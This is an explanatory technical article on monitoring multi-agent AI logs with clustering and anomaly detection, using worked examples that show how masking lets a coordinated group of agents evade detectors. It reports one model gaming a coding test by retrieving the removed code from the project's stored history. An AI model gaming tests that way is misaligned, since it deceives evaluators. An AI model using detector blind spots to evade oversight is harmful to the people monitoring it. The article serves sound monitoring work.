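# Clustering and anomaly detection on agent interaction logs: setting a baseline and flagging emergent behaviour

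## Agent logs, baselines and emergent behaviour

Clustering groups similar records without a predefined list of groups. Anomaly detection looks for records that depart from what is normal. Both are old statistical tools. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, date the statistical study of outliers to the nineteenth century and list credit-card fraud, network intrusion and spacecraft faults among the uses of anomaly detection. Researchers now apply both tools to the logs of AI agents. An *agent* is a program, here usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions such as calling tools and sending messages.

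Agents increasingly work in groups. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company where an agent that processes new hires has to coordinate with others that set up computer access and payroll. The monitoring described here is meant to learn such a group's normal behaviour from its logs and flag departures from it, without labelled examples of failure.

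### A log of three agents

Suppose that three agents, a planner, an analyst and a checker, have to report a shop's weekly sales. An invented log of one run could look like this:

| Span | Parent | Start | Length | Agent | Step | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 09:00:00 | 48 s | planner | whole run | "Report last week's sales by region" |
| 2 | 1 | 09:00:04 | 1 s | planner | message to analyst | "Fetch the four regional totals" |
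| 3 | 1 | 09:00:06 | 14 s | analyst | work on request | |
| 4 | 3 | 09:00:09 | 6 s | analyst | tool call | query sales database, 4 rows returned |
| 5 | 3 | 09:00:18 | 1 s | analyst | message to checker | "Totals attached, please confirm" |
| 6 | 1 | 09:00:21 | 13 s | checker | work on request | |
| 7 | 6 | 09:00:24 | 7 s | checker | tool call | query sales database, 4 rows returned |
| 8 | 6 | 09:00:32 | 1 s | checker | message to planner | "Totals match" |
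| 9 | 1 | 09:00:41 | 3 s | planner | tool call | write report file |

Each row is a *span*, one timed step of the work. The term comes from software engineering. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what programs do, and *Traces*, part of its documentation, defines a span as a unit of work and gives it a name, a start time, an end time and the identifier of a parent span. Spans 4 and 5 have span 3 as their parent because the analyst ran the query and sent the message as part of that step. A *message* is text that one agent sends to another (spans 2, 5 and 8). A *tool call* is an agent's use of a program outside the language model, such as a database or a file system (spans 4, 7 and 9).

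The nine spans together make up a *trace*, the ordered record of one run. It shows which agent acted, what it called, what it sent and received, when, and at what cost. Cost is usually measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes and that its provider charges for. If the shop's owner asked ten minutes later to add last year's figures, the agents would produce a second trace, and a shared conversation identifier would link the two into one *session*. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, requires that identifier on every span for this purpose.

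Statistical methods work on numbers, so each unit of log has to be turned into a *feature vector*, a list of numbers that represents it. If the features are the counts of messages, tool calls and errors, plus the duration in seconds, the run above becomes (3, 3, 0, 48). The unit could also be a single action, everything one agent did in an hour (an agent-hour), or everything the group did in an hour (a group-hour). A *baseline* is a statistical description of normal behaviour, built from the vectors of a reference period or a set of trusted runs. Normal behaviour changes over time, which is called *drift*, so a baseline becomes outdated.

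Real logs are less complete than the invented one. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which still has the status "Development", defines standard operation names for invoking an agent and executing a tool, but none specifically for a message from one agent to another. It also leaves message text unrecorded unless a developer opts in, since the text may contain personal data. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools widely capture what a single agent does, but capture interactions between agents much less consistently. They point out that a log must preserve who took part in an exchange and how the steps relate, as well as what happened at each end. These gaps make it harder to monitor a group of agents, because the behaviour of interest passes through their interactions,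 the part of the record most likely to be incomplete.

### What makes a pattern emergent

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines emergent behaviours as those that a system of interacting parts exhibits but that no part exhibits when viewed individually. In a log, *emergent behaviour* is a group pattern that arises from the agents' interaction and that nobody specified for any single agent.

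A loop of mutual requests is the simplest case. Suppose the analyst is told to send final totals only after the checker has confirmed them, and the checker is told to confirm only totals marked final. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they make the two agents trade requests for confirmation and requests for final totals until the budget runs out. Reid and colleagues list conversational loops among the communication failures of agent groups.

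In the other example, the agents converge on a workaround. The sales database starts to time out. The analyst finds that last night's backup holds the same table and notes this in a file that all three agents can read. An hour later, every query in the log goes to the backup, although no agent's instructions mention it.

If all three agents run on the same language model, each might have found the backup independently, and the log would show nearly the same convergence without any interaction. Reid and colleagues treat the correlated weaknesses of similar models as a separate failure mode, which they call monoculture collapse. To tell independent discovery from interaction, an investigator would have to check whether the other agents opened the notes file before they changed course.

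Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, put the idea formally. Let F be a specification, a test that returns true if behaviour is acceptable and false otherwise. Let π₁ to π_N be the policies (the rules of behaviour) of N agents, and π the joint policy that results when they run together. The system has an emergent property when

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N)

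that is, when the verdict on the group differs from the verdict reached by testing every agent alone and requiring all of them to pass. As written, the inequality covers both directions: a group can fail although every member passes, and it can pass although some member fails. The experiments in the paper concern failures. In one of them, two agents on a grid must each reach a target by way of a single bottleneck between them. Altmann and colleagues derived each agent's behaviour without reference to the other agent, ran the two together, and saw performance drop, whether the agents planned their routes or learned them.

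*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that testing each agent separately, however thoroughly, cannot rule out unsafe behaviour when agents interact. The paper models agents as abstract machines that can send one another numbers, and calls a system unsafe if any agent ever requests a machine from a designated set. It gives examples of pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe together. The proof does not show how common such pairs are in practice, but their existence is a reason to examine the log of the whole group as well as the individual agents.

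Emergent and harmful are separate properties. Altmann and colleagues mention ant colonies, whose efficient foraging emerges from local coordination, alongside market crashes, which emerge from feedback among traders. Harm also occurs without emergence: a single agent that deletes the sales table has done damage that owes nothing to the other two. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) accordingly speaks of emergent behaviours as "benign or harmful", and according to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) the judgement probably has to be made from the perspective of the entire system of people and machines. (Usage does vary. Altmann and colleagues, later in their paper, keep the word for patterns that break the designer's overall intention, which builds the fault into the definition.)

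The workaround is a useful fix if the backup is current and the agents are allowed to read it. If the backup is a day old, the reports are wrong, and if it holds customer records that the agents had no permission to read, there has been a breach. The log could be identical in all three cases. A statistical method can detect that the queries moved, but a person who knows what the backup contains has to determine which case applies.

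### Three kinds of anomaly

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. It describes normal behaviour with a probability density p⁺ and counts an observation x as an anomaly if p⁺(x) ≤ τ, for some small threshold τ. In practice nobody knows p⁺ for a group of agents, so the methods estimate, in different ways, where it is low.

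A *point anomaly* is a single record that is unusual compared with all the others. An example is a database query that runs for forty minutes when such queries normally take six or seven seconds.

A *contextual anomaly* is a record that is unusual only in its setting. Suppose the planner writes the report file before the checker has replied. The tool, file and duration match span 9, but the write comes too early in the run. Chandola and colleagues separate the attributes that define the context (here, what came before) from those that describe the behaviour (here, the write itself), and stress that whoever sets up the problem has to specify the context.

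A *collective anomaly* is a set of records that is unusual as a whole, although each record may look normal alone. The loop of requests is an example, with forty messages between analyst and checker that are each much like span 5. In Ruff and colleagues' terms, each message can be probable under the distribution of single messages while the series is improbable under the joint distribution of series.

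Emergent behaviour tends to appear as collective anomalies, which detectors built for point anomalies do not necessarily detect. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) warns that some of these detectors miss collective and contextual anomalies altogether. Chandola and colleagues observed in 2009 that most algorithmic research dealt with simple anomalies, although the interesting ones in most applications were complex.

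Changing the unit of analysis sometimes helps. If the unit is a whole run, the loop might have the feature vector (40, 0, 0, 300), which is far from (3, 3, 0, 48), so a collective anomaly among messages becomes a point anomaly among runs. The shared workaround is harder to detect this way. Every run still has ordinary counts of messages and calls, so the change appears only in a feature such as "share of queries that go to the backup", which somebody must have thought to include. Detection can also fail through *masking*, in which many similar anomalies make one another look normal. After a month in which all agents query the backup, a detector fitted to that month would treat a query to the proper database as anomalous.

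### Discovery and alerting

Methods such as k-means, DBSCAN and isolation forests serve two purposes. In *discovery*, an analysis sorts logs into types of behaviour, and a person reads samples of each type to find out what the agents have been doing. In *alerting*, a detector scores each new record against a baseline and flags the extreme ones, often while the agents are still running.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, discovers distinctive behaviour by comparing groups of agent runs, such as runs by different models on the same test. It splits the runs into single actions. A language model summarises each action without the task details, and a second model turns the summaries into vectors. The tool then marks regions where one group has many more actions than the others, and a reviewer reads a few actions from each. On Commit0, a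 test in which agents must rewrite code that the test's makers have removed, one region that stood out for MiniMax-M2.5 consisted of commands that looked up the original code in the project's stored history. After the maintainers blocked this access, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

The tool looks for what is more frequent in one group than in another, rather than what is rare overall. It therefore needs a comparison group, and it would miss a habit that all the groups share equally.

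Researchers can also discover behaviours without a clustering algorithm. *Gym-Anything* (2026) used a language model to identify recurring behaviours in shuffled batches of summaries from 2,981 agent runs. One was the retry loop, in which an agent repeats an action that has had no effect. Another was switching from a program's graphical interface to the command line or some other tool, which occurred in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Each run involved a single agent, but both patterns have obvious counterparts in groups of agents.

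### Why labels are scarce

Engineers need clustering and anomaly detection because collections of traces marked "normal" or "faulty" seldom exist. With a few thousand such traces, they could train an ordinary classifier instead. Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *LLM4Log*, list limited labelled data among the persistent problems with conventional software logs. Ruff and colleagues write that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that when they do, they usually fail to cover everything that could count as anomalous.

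Emergent behaviour poses a more basic problem than the cost of labelling, because nobody can list in advance which behaviours to look for. The history lookup illustrates this too. Zhong and colleagues showed the language model Claude Opus 4.6 a command of that type from another coding test and asked whether it was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only when it had the report describing the exploit.

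Without labels, there are two ways to fit a detector. An *unsupervised detector* learns from unlabelled data that may already contain anomalies, and assumes they are rare. A *one-class detector* learns only from data believed to be normal, so it needs runs that someone has vetted, or at least runs from a period that everyone trusts. The difference matters because a detector fitted to data that already contain a loop may learn the loop as normal. Writers use these terms differently. Ruff and colleagues count one-class methods as unsupervised, others call them semi-supervised, and Zhong and colleagues use "unsupervised monitoring" for a process that ends with a human reader.

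### Measuring a detector

Labels remain necessary for finding out how well a detector works, and researchers therefore test detectors on collections where somebody has established the truth. Take 100 runs, of which 10 are anomalous:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous runs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Normal runs | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are anomalous, here 10%. *Recall* is the share of true anomalies that the detector flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal cases that it flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true anomalies, 8 of 17, or 47%. Slightly more than half of the flagged runs in this example are therefore normal, and precision falls further as anomalies become rarer, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

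All of these figures except the base rate depend on the operator's threshold. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is independent of the threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one anomalous and one normal run; if the anomalous run scores higher in 810 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. A high AUROC means the ranking is good, but there may still be no threshold that gives a workable number of false alarms.

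Discovery needs a different measure because it produces a list of actions for a reviewer to read. Zhong and colleagues evaluate *Hodoscope* by counting how many actions a reviewer must read to reach the first confirmed case of misbehaviour, and do not report precision or recall. On their three test collections, the averages were 1, 4 and 3 actions, compared with 6, 91 and 29 for actions drawn at random. A variant based on HDBSCAN, an extension of DBSCAN, needed 4, 20 and 87, so it did worse than random drawing on the third collection.

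## How k-means, DBSCAN and isolation forests score a log

All three methods take a table of feature vectors and return a grouping of the rows or a score for each row. The invented table below covers one hour for fifteen agents. Each row is an agent-hour with two features, the number of messages the agent sent and the number of distinct recipients. In the scaled vector, the message count is divided by 10 and the recipient count is unchanged, so that ordinary agents differ by about the same amount on both features.

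| Agent | Messages | Recipients | Scaled vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 | (2.0, 3) |
| 2 | 22 | 2 | (2.2, 2) |
| 3 | 24 | 3 | (2.4, 3) |
| 4 | 26 | 4 | (2.6, 4) |
| 5 | 28 | 3 | (2.8, 3) |
| 6 | 30 | 2 | (3.0, 2) |
| 7 | 32 | 3 | (3.2, 3) |
| 8 | 34 | 4 | (3.4, 4) |
| 9 | 36 | 3 | (3.6, 3) |
| 10 | 38 | 3 | (3.8, 3) |
| 11 | 77 | 9 | (7.7, 9) |
| 12 | 79 | 8 | (7.9, 8) |
| 13 | 81 | 10 | (8.1, 10) |
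| 14 | 83 | 9 | (8.3, 9) |
| 15 | 140 | 1 | (14.0, 1) |

Agents 1 to 10 are the main group. Agent 15 is a lone outlier that sent 140 messages to a single recipient. Agents 11 to 14 have changed their behaviour together, each sending about 80 messages to between eight and ten recipients. Suppose these four now copy every update to most of their colleagues, each in response to the copies it receives, although no agent's instructions mention this. That would be emergent behaviour, and a useful monitor would flag it along with agent 15.

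### K-means

K-means divides the table into k clusters, where the analyst chooses k. Each cluster has a centre, which is the average of its members, and the method looks for the division that minimises

J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the vector of agent-hour i, c(i) is the cluster it belongs to, and μ_c(i) is the centre of that cluster. J is the sum of the squared distances between each point and the centre of its cluster.

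The algorithm starts from k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until no point changes cluster. No step can increase J, so the algorithm always stops.

With k = 2, agents 1 and 11 serve as the first centres. Agents 2 to 10 join agent 1, and agents 12 to 14 join agent 11. Agent 15 is far from both centres, but it joins agent 11 because that distance is 10.2, compared with 12.2 to agent 1. The centres then move to (2.9, 3.0) and (9.2, 7.4). The second pass changes nothing, so the loop stops with J = 89.5.

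The result can depend on the initial centres. If these are agents 1 and 15, the four moved agents are closer to agent 1 and join the main group. The loop then stops with agent 15 in a cluster of its own and J = 186.7, which is more than twice as high. Analysts therefore usually run the loop from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest J.

K-means does not flag anything by itself, so the analyst has to add a rule, commonly one that flags points far from their centre. In the better of the two solutions above, agent 15 is 8.0 from its centre and no other agent is more than 2.8 from its own, so a threshold of 3 flags only agent 15. The rule does not flag the four agents that moved, because their move caused k-means to place a centre near them.

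The other common rule flags members of small clusters. With k = 3, k-means finds clusters of ten, four and one, and J falls to 9.5. The distance rule no longer works, because agent 15 is its own centre, at distance zero, and the four moved agents are closer to their centre than some ordinary agents are to theirs. Flagging clusters with fewer than three members catches agent 15, and flagging those with fewer than five also catches the moved agents. But with k = 2, flagging clusters with fewer than five members catches none of them, because the odd agents form a single cluster of five.

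Analysts cannot use J to choose k, because the lowest attainable J never rises as k increases and reaches zero when every point has its own cluster. They use other criteria, two of which appear below in a study of driving logs.

### DBSCAN

DBSCAN, which dates from 1996, stands for "density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise". The analyst does not choose the number of clusters, but sets a radius ε and a minimum number of points, usually written MinPts. The method then sorts the points as follows:

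- A *core point* has at least MinPts points within the radius, counting itself.
- A *border point* has fewer, but lies within the radius of a core point.
- A *noise point* is neither.

Core points within the radius of one another belong to the same cluster, and so do core points linked by a chain of such neighbours. Border points join the cluster of a nearby core point. Noise points belong to no cluster and are the natural points to flag as anomalies.

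With a radius of 1.5 and MinPts of 4, every agent in the main group has at least six points within the radius, so all ten are core points and form one cluster. Agent 15 is noise because its nearest neighbour is 9.3 away. Agents 11 and 14 each have all four moved agents within the radius, so they are core points. Agents 12 and 13 are 2.0 apart, so each has only three points within the radius and is a border point. The moved agents therefore form a second cluster, and the detector treats them as normal.

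Raising MinPts to 5 leaves the main group unaffected, but the four moved agents are no longer core points. All four become noise along with agent 15, although the log is the same. If a fifth agent then adopted their behaviour and its point fell in the middle of the four, they would become a cluster again and the alert on them would disappear. DBSCAN can therefore stop flagging a new behaviour because more agents adopt it.

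DBSCAN's designers suggested choosing the radius from a plot of each point's distance to its fourth-nearest neighbour, sorted from largest to smallest. The radius is set where the distances level off. In the table, this distance is 10.4 for agent 15, between 6.0 and 7.6 for the moved agents, and below 1.2 for the rest. Any radius between 1.2 and 6.0 gives the results just described. With a radius of 0.5 and MinPts at 4, all fifteen agents would be noise, and with a radius of 6.1 the moved agents would merge with the main group. The safe range is wide here because the table was made to have clear gaps, and real logs may have none.

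Unlike k-means, DBSCAN can find clusters of any shape, such as a long curved band. But it uses a single radius, and one that suits a dense cluster may break up a sparse one. HDBSCAN deals with this by examining many density levels and keeping the clusters that persist across them, though the analyst still has to set a minimum cluster size.

### Isolation forests

Most detectors describe what is normal and then look for departures. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, proposed isolating the anomalies directly. Their method repeatedly cuts the data at random places, and a point that stands apart takes fewer cuts to isolate than a point in a crowd.

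An isolation tree makes these cuts by picking a feature at random, picking a random split value between that feature's lowest and highest values, and dividing the points in two. It then repeats this on each part until every point is alone. The *path length* of a point x, h(x), is the number of splits needed to isolate it. One tree for the table might first split on messages at 97, which isolates agent 15 after a single cut. The next split, on recipients at 6, could separate the four moved agents from the main group, and a third, on recipients at 9.5, would isolate agent 13.

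A single tree is mostly luck, so the method averages over many trees, each grown on a small random sample of the data. Weka's *IsolationForest*, an implementation in a free machine-learning package, grows 100 trees on 256 points each unless the user changes the settings. The anomaly score is

s(x, n) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n))

where E[h(x)] is the average path length over the trees and n is the number of points in each tree's sample. The term c(n) makes samples of different sizes comparable:

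c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n, with H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m

c(n) is the average path length of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree, a data structure whose branches resemble those of an isolation tree. For n = 256, c(n) is about 10.2, so a point with an average path of 4 scores 2^(−4/10.2), or about 0.76. A point whose average path equals c(n) scores exactly 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the path gets shorter.

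For a single feature, nobody needs to grow any trees to find the average. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the expected path length exactly. With the values sorted as x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, it is

E[h(xᵢ)] = Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁), for j from 2 to i, plus Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ), for j from i+1 to n

Each term corresponds to one gap between neighbouring values. A cut in that gap lengthens the path of xᵢ only if it comes before any cut closer to xᵢ. Since cuts fall uniformly, the probability of this is the gap's width divided by the distance from xᵢ to the gap's far side.

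Consider agent 15, using messages only. The gap next to it, from 83 to 140, counts fully and contributes 1. The gap between the main group and the moved agents is 39 messages wide, and its far side is 102 messages away, so it contributes 0.38. The twelve small gaps inside the two groups add 0.26 between them. The expected path is 1.64 splits, and since c(15) is 4.64, the score is 0.78. The same calculation for every agent gives this ranking:

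| Agent | Expected path | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (lone outlier) | 1.64 | 0.78 |
| 14 (moved) | 4.03 | 0.55 |
| 1 (main group) | 4.09 | 0.54 |
| 11 (moved) | 4.11 | 0.54 |
| 10 (main group) | 4.53 | 0.51 |
| 13 (moved) | 4.72 | 0.49 |
| 12 (moved) | 4.74 | 0.49 |
| 2 to 9 (main group) | 5.01 to 5.83 | 0.42 to 0.47 |

Agent 15 scores as by far the most anomalous. The four moved agents are mixed in with agents 1 and 10, which are unusual only in having sent the fewest and the most messages in the main group. Trees that also split on recipient count would probably separate the moved agents better, since those agents' counts are far from everyone else's.

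Turning scores into flags requires a cut-off. Many implementations have a *contamination* setting, in which the user states what share of the data is anomalous. The setting places the cut-off so that this share of the fitted data lies above it, and does not change the trees or the scores. With contamination at 1/15, the detector flags agent 15. With the true value for this table, 5/15, it flags agents 15, 14, 1, 11 and 10, of which two are false alarms, and it misses two moved agents. The setting is effectively a guess at the base rate. At 5%, the detector flags about 50 of every 1,000 records in the fitted data even if all of them are normal.

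Mathematicians worked out much of the theory long after isolation forests became popular. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proved that the method is effective at detecting geometrically isolated points. Zheng and colleagues showed that a lone point at the edge of a single feature has the shortest expected path if the gap between it and the other points exceeds U²/L, where U is the widest gap among the other points and L is the narrowest. In the table, U²/L is 39²/2, or about 760, while agent 15's gap is only 57. Agent 15 still comes first, so the condition is far stricter than necessary.

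Zheng and colleagues also show that the method is less sensitive to anomalies in the middle of the data than to those at the edge. Suppose a sixteenth agent sent 58 messages, in the gap between the main group and the moved agents. It is about 20 messages from its nearest neighbour on either side, but a tree must cut on both sides to isolate it. Its expected path length is 3.58, which gives a score of 0.59, well below agent 15's. *A Mathematical Assessment of the Isolation Tree Method for Outliers Detection* (2020) presents counterexamples where the original method is inconclusive and argues that it cannot come with any certificate of quality.

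### How the moved group escapes

The verdicts on the table, side by side, are as follows. The k-means rows use the solution with the lowest J.

| Method and setting | Agent 15 | Agents 11 to 14 | Agents 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, k = 2, distance above 3 | flagged | missed | pass |
| K-means, k = 3, distance above 3 | missed | missed | pass |
| K-means, k = 3, cluster smaller than 3 | flagged | missed | pass |
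| K-means, k = 3, cluster smaller than 5 | flagged | flagged | pass |
| DBSCAN, radius 1.5, MinPts 4 | flagged | missed | pass |
| DBSCAN, radius 1.5, MinPts 5 | flagged | flagged | pass |
| Isolation forest on messages, contamination 1/15 | flagged | missed | pass |
| Isolation forest on messages, contamination 5/15 | flagged | two flagged | two flagged |

All but one of the settings flag the lone outlier. Only two flag the whole moved group, and both use a minimum size just above four. An analyst who did not know how many agents had changed would have had no reason to choose that size.

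This is masking, and the isolation forest can measure it directly. If agents 11, 12 and 14 are removed from the table, so that agent 13 has moved alone, its expected path on messages is 2.34 and its score is 0.68, the second-highest after agent 15. When the other three are put back, agent 13's behaviour is unchanged, but its path rises to 4.72 and its score drops to 0.49, below those of two ordinary agents.

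Masking also affects much simpler detectors, such as the common rule that flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean. For agents 1 to 10, the mean is 29 messages and the standard deviation is 5.7, so agent 15 is 19 standard deviations out and the moved agents are at least 8. When all fifteen agents are included, the anomalies raise the mean to 50 and the standard deviation to 33. Agent 15 is then only 2.7 standard deviations out and the moved agents are about one, so the rule flags no agents.

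This is a serious weakness for detecting emergent behaviour, which often involves many agents at once. A habit that spreads by interaction may start with one agent, when a detector has a good chance of flagging it, and become harder to detect as more agents adopt it. An investigator looking for coordination may reverse the usual rule and treat a new dense cluster as suspicious, which none of the detectors above does by default.

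### Subsampling and scoring groups

One remedy is to fit the detector on small random samples. Liu, Ting and Zhou claimed in a 2012 paper that subsampling lets isolation forests deal effectively with masking and swamping. Swamping is the opposite error to masking, in which normal points close to anomalies look anomalous.

A rough calculation shows why sampling can help. Suppose a log of 10,000 agent-hours includes 100 from agents that have moved to the same unusual spot, and two cuts are enough to separate this spot from the rest. In a tree grown on the whole log, isolating an average member of the group then takes about c(100), or 8.4, further cuts. Since c(10,000) is 17.6, the score is 2^(−10.4/17.6), or 0.66. A sample of 256 would contain only two or three members of the group. With three, isolating a member takes about c(3), or 1.7, further cuts. Since c(256) is 10.2, the score is 2^(−3.7/10.2),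 or 0.78.

Sampling reduces the number of points in a group but not the group's share of the data. If the moved agents account for 20% of the log, a sample of 256 contains about 51 of them, a tree needs about 7.0 further cuts, and the score falls to 0.54, close to that of an average point. Subsampling therefore helps detect small groups but loses its effect when a behaviour has become common. Rare but legitimate activity, such as a weekly backup, also becomes easier to isolate because small samples contain few examples of it. The encyclopedia article *Isolation forest* mentions SCiForest, a 2010 extension aimed at clustered anomalies. *Isolation-Based Outlier Detection* (2024), the manual of a free software package, lists SCiForest among the package's methods.

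The other remedy is to score groups of agents instead of single points, which makes a modest shift shared by several agents easier to see. In the main group, the standard deviation of messages is 5.7. If one agent sends 10 more messages than the mean, it is 1.7 standard deviations out, which is unremarkable. If four agents each send 10 more, their average is 3.5 standard deviations out, because the average of four independent agents varies half as much as a single agent.

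Choosing which agents to group is difficult. Fifteen agents can form 1,365 different groups of four. If the agents' counts follow a bell curve, the average of four counts will fall at least 3.5 standard deviations from the mean by chance about once in 2,000 cases, so an analyst who tested every possible group each hour would expect roughly two false alarms every three hours. Testing only groups of agents that have exchanged messages reduces the number of groups, if the log records those exchanges.

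A simpler version scores each group-hour, for instance by the total number of messages all fifteen agents sent in that hour. This avoids having to choose groups, but it leaves fewer records for learning what is normal. A 30-day month has 10,800 agent-hours for fifteen agents but only 720 group-hours. The total also does not show which agents changed, and opposite changes can cancel out.

### Scaling and text embeddings

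K-means and DBSCAN rely on distances, which depend on the units of each feature. The centre of the main group is at 29 messages and 3 recipients. One further agent sent 38 messages to 3 recipients, which is ordinary. Another sent 30 messages to 12 recipients, three times as many recipients as any agent in the main group had. In raw counts, the two are almost equally far from the centre, at 9.0 and 9.1. After scaling, the distances are 0.9 and 9.0. Without scaling, a difference of one message counts as much as a difference of one recipient, and the feature with the larger numbers tends to determine the result.

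A standard way to scale a feature is to subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. As with the three-standard-deviations rule, anomalies inflate the standard deviation, so scaling can partly mask them before any detector runs. The choice of units doesn't affect isolation forests, because a tree picks features without regard to their range and then cuts at a uniformly random point within that range. Taking logarithms does change their results, because it shrinks the gaps between large values more than those between small ones.

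To compare message texts, analysts use an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. With so many dimensions, distances between texts tend to become alike. Suppose that each number in the list varies independently and follows the same bell curve. The standard deviation of the squared distance between two random points is then √(2/d) times its mean, where d is the number of dimensions. It equals the mean for d = 2 but is only 4.5% of it for d = 1,000. DBSCAN's radius then has almost no useful range, because a slightly smaller one turns nearly everything into noise and a slightly larger one puts nearly everything into a single cluster.

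Real embeddings are less extreme because their numbers are correlated. Analysts also often compress them to a few dimensions before clustering, but the compression has its own settings and may discard the difference that matters.

An isolation forest can also miss a change in the counts when they are combined with an embedding. If an analyst adds the two counts from the table to an embedding of 1,000 numbers, only 0.2% of an isolation tree's splits will initially use a count. Liu, Ting and Zhou reported in 2012 that their method works well on data with many irrelevant features, but a change visible in only two of 1,002 features is a severe case. The analyst can avoid this problem by running separate detectors on the counts and the text, but must then set a second threshold.

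Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, encountered the effect of dimension with far fewer numbers. They simulated 500 agents, representing people, that share information and form views about what the others know, to see whether the agents ended up with one shared view or several. They chose DBSCAN because the number of clusters changed during a run, which ruled out methods that need that number in advance. After "substantial experimentation", they kept the radius at 0.35 but lowered MinPts from 26 when each agent's state had two numbers to 22 for four, 14 for eight and 5 for sixteen. This is workable in a simulation, where researchers can rerun the model and inspect the result. Monitoring real agents for unknown behaviour is harder because it is unclear what the right clusters should look like.

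### Why the number of clusters depends on the settings

Analysts using clustering for discovery want to know how many kinds of behaviour a log contains. Two recent studies show how much the answer depends on the method and its settings. Both cluster records of behaviour without labels, though neither concerns language-model agents.

Laughter (2026), in *Urban Deceleration Behavior Modes Under Scene Context*, extracted 1,219 events in which a vehicle slowed down behind another from 234 urban driving logs, and described each by 19 features such as peak deceleration and the gap to the vehicle ahead. HDBSCAN, with a minimum cluster size of 30, found no clusters and labelled every event as noise. K-means on the same vectors gave four clusters:

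| Cluster | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle, anticipatory slowing | 765 | 62.8% |
| Reaction to a closing gap | 373 | 30.6% |
| Abrupt, brake-like slowing | 59 | 4.8% |
| Outliers | 22 | 1.8% |

The four clusters were stable but not well separated. Laughter repeated the analysis on 50 random resamples of the events and compared the groupings by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index averaged 0.90 for k = 4 and 0.62 for k = 6. The silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, was only 0.285 out of a maximum of 1.

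These results are compatible. K-means returns k clusters whether or not the data has gaps, and it can divide a continuous gradient the same way each time. HDBSCAN looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones, and Laughter concludes from its failure that the events form a continuous gradient. If so, the four clusters are a convenient way to describe the events, but the borders between them don't mark gaps in the data. A monitor that alerted whenever a driver moved between clusters would often be reacting to a very small change.

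The smallest clusters matter most for anomaly detection. Laughter treated the cluster of 22 as outliers because its members were extreme on several features at once, and kept the cluster of 59 as a genuine type of behaviour. That judgement was sensible, but a person made it after looking at the contents. A rule that flagged every cluster below 5% of the data would have flagged both. HDBSCAN could not have reported the 22 events as a cluster, since its minimum cluster size was 30.

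Subsets of the data can also give different clusters. Laughter refitted k-means within separate speed ranges and compared the results with the clusters for the whole dataset. Agreement was 0.82 at medium speed but only 0.17 at low speed, so the clusters for all traffic describe slow traffic poorly. Agent logs could have the same problem if, for example, night-time batch jobs and daytime requests are clustered together.

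He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, examined agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward. Their tool looked for starting situations in which such an agent earned less reward than a rival trained on its own records. The researchers then grouped the agent's runs from these situations by *hierarchical clustering*, which begins with every run as its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters until one is left. The number of behaviour types depends on where the analyst stops merging. He and colleagues tried three cut-offs, expressed as fractions of the largest merging distance, and averaged the counts over five repetitions:

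| Task | Cut-off 0.10 | Cut-off 0.20 | Cut-off 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 100.2 | 25.4 | 3.8 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 1,029.8 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| Walker2D (a two-legged robot) | 1,505.6 | 1,111.2 | 445.2 |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The tool had found an average of 105.6 problem situations in CartPole, so at the lowest cut-off almost every run was its own type, while at the highest the same runs formed about four types. No single figure in that row is the true number of behaviours. MountainCar had three or four types at every cut-off, which He and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the task, in which the agent has few possible states and actions. A reported number of behaviours is better supported if it holds when the settings change, as it does for MountainCar.

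## Setting a baseline for a group of agents and updating it

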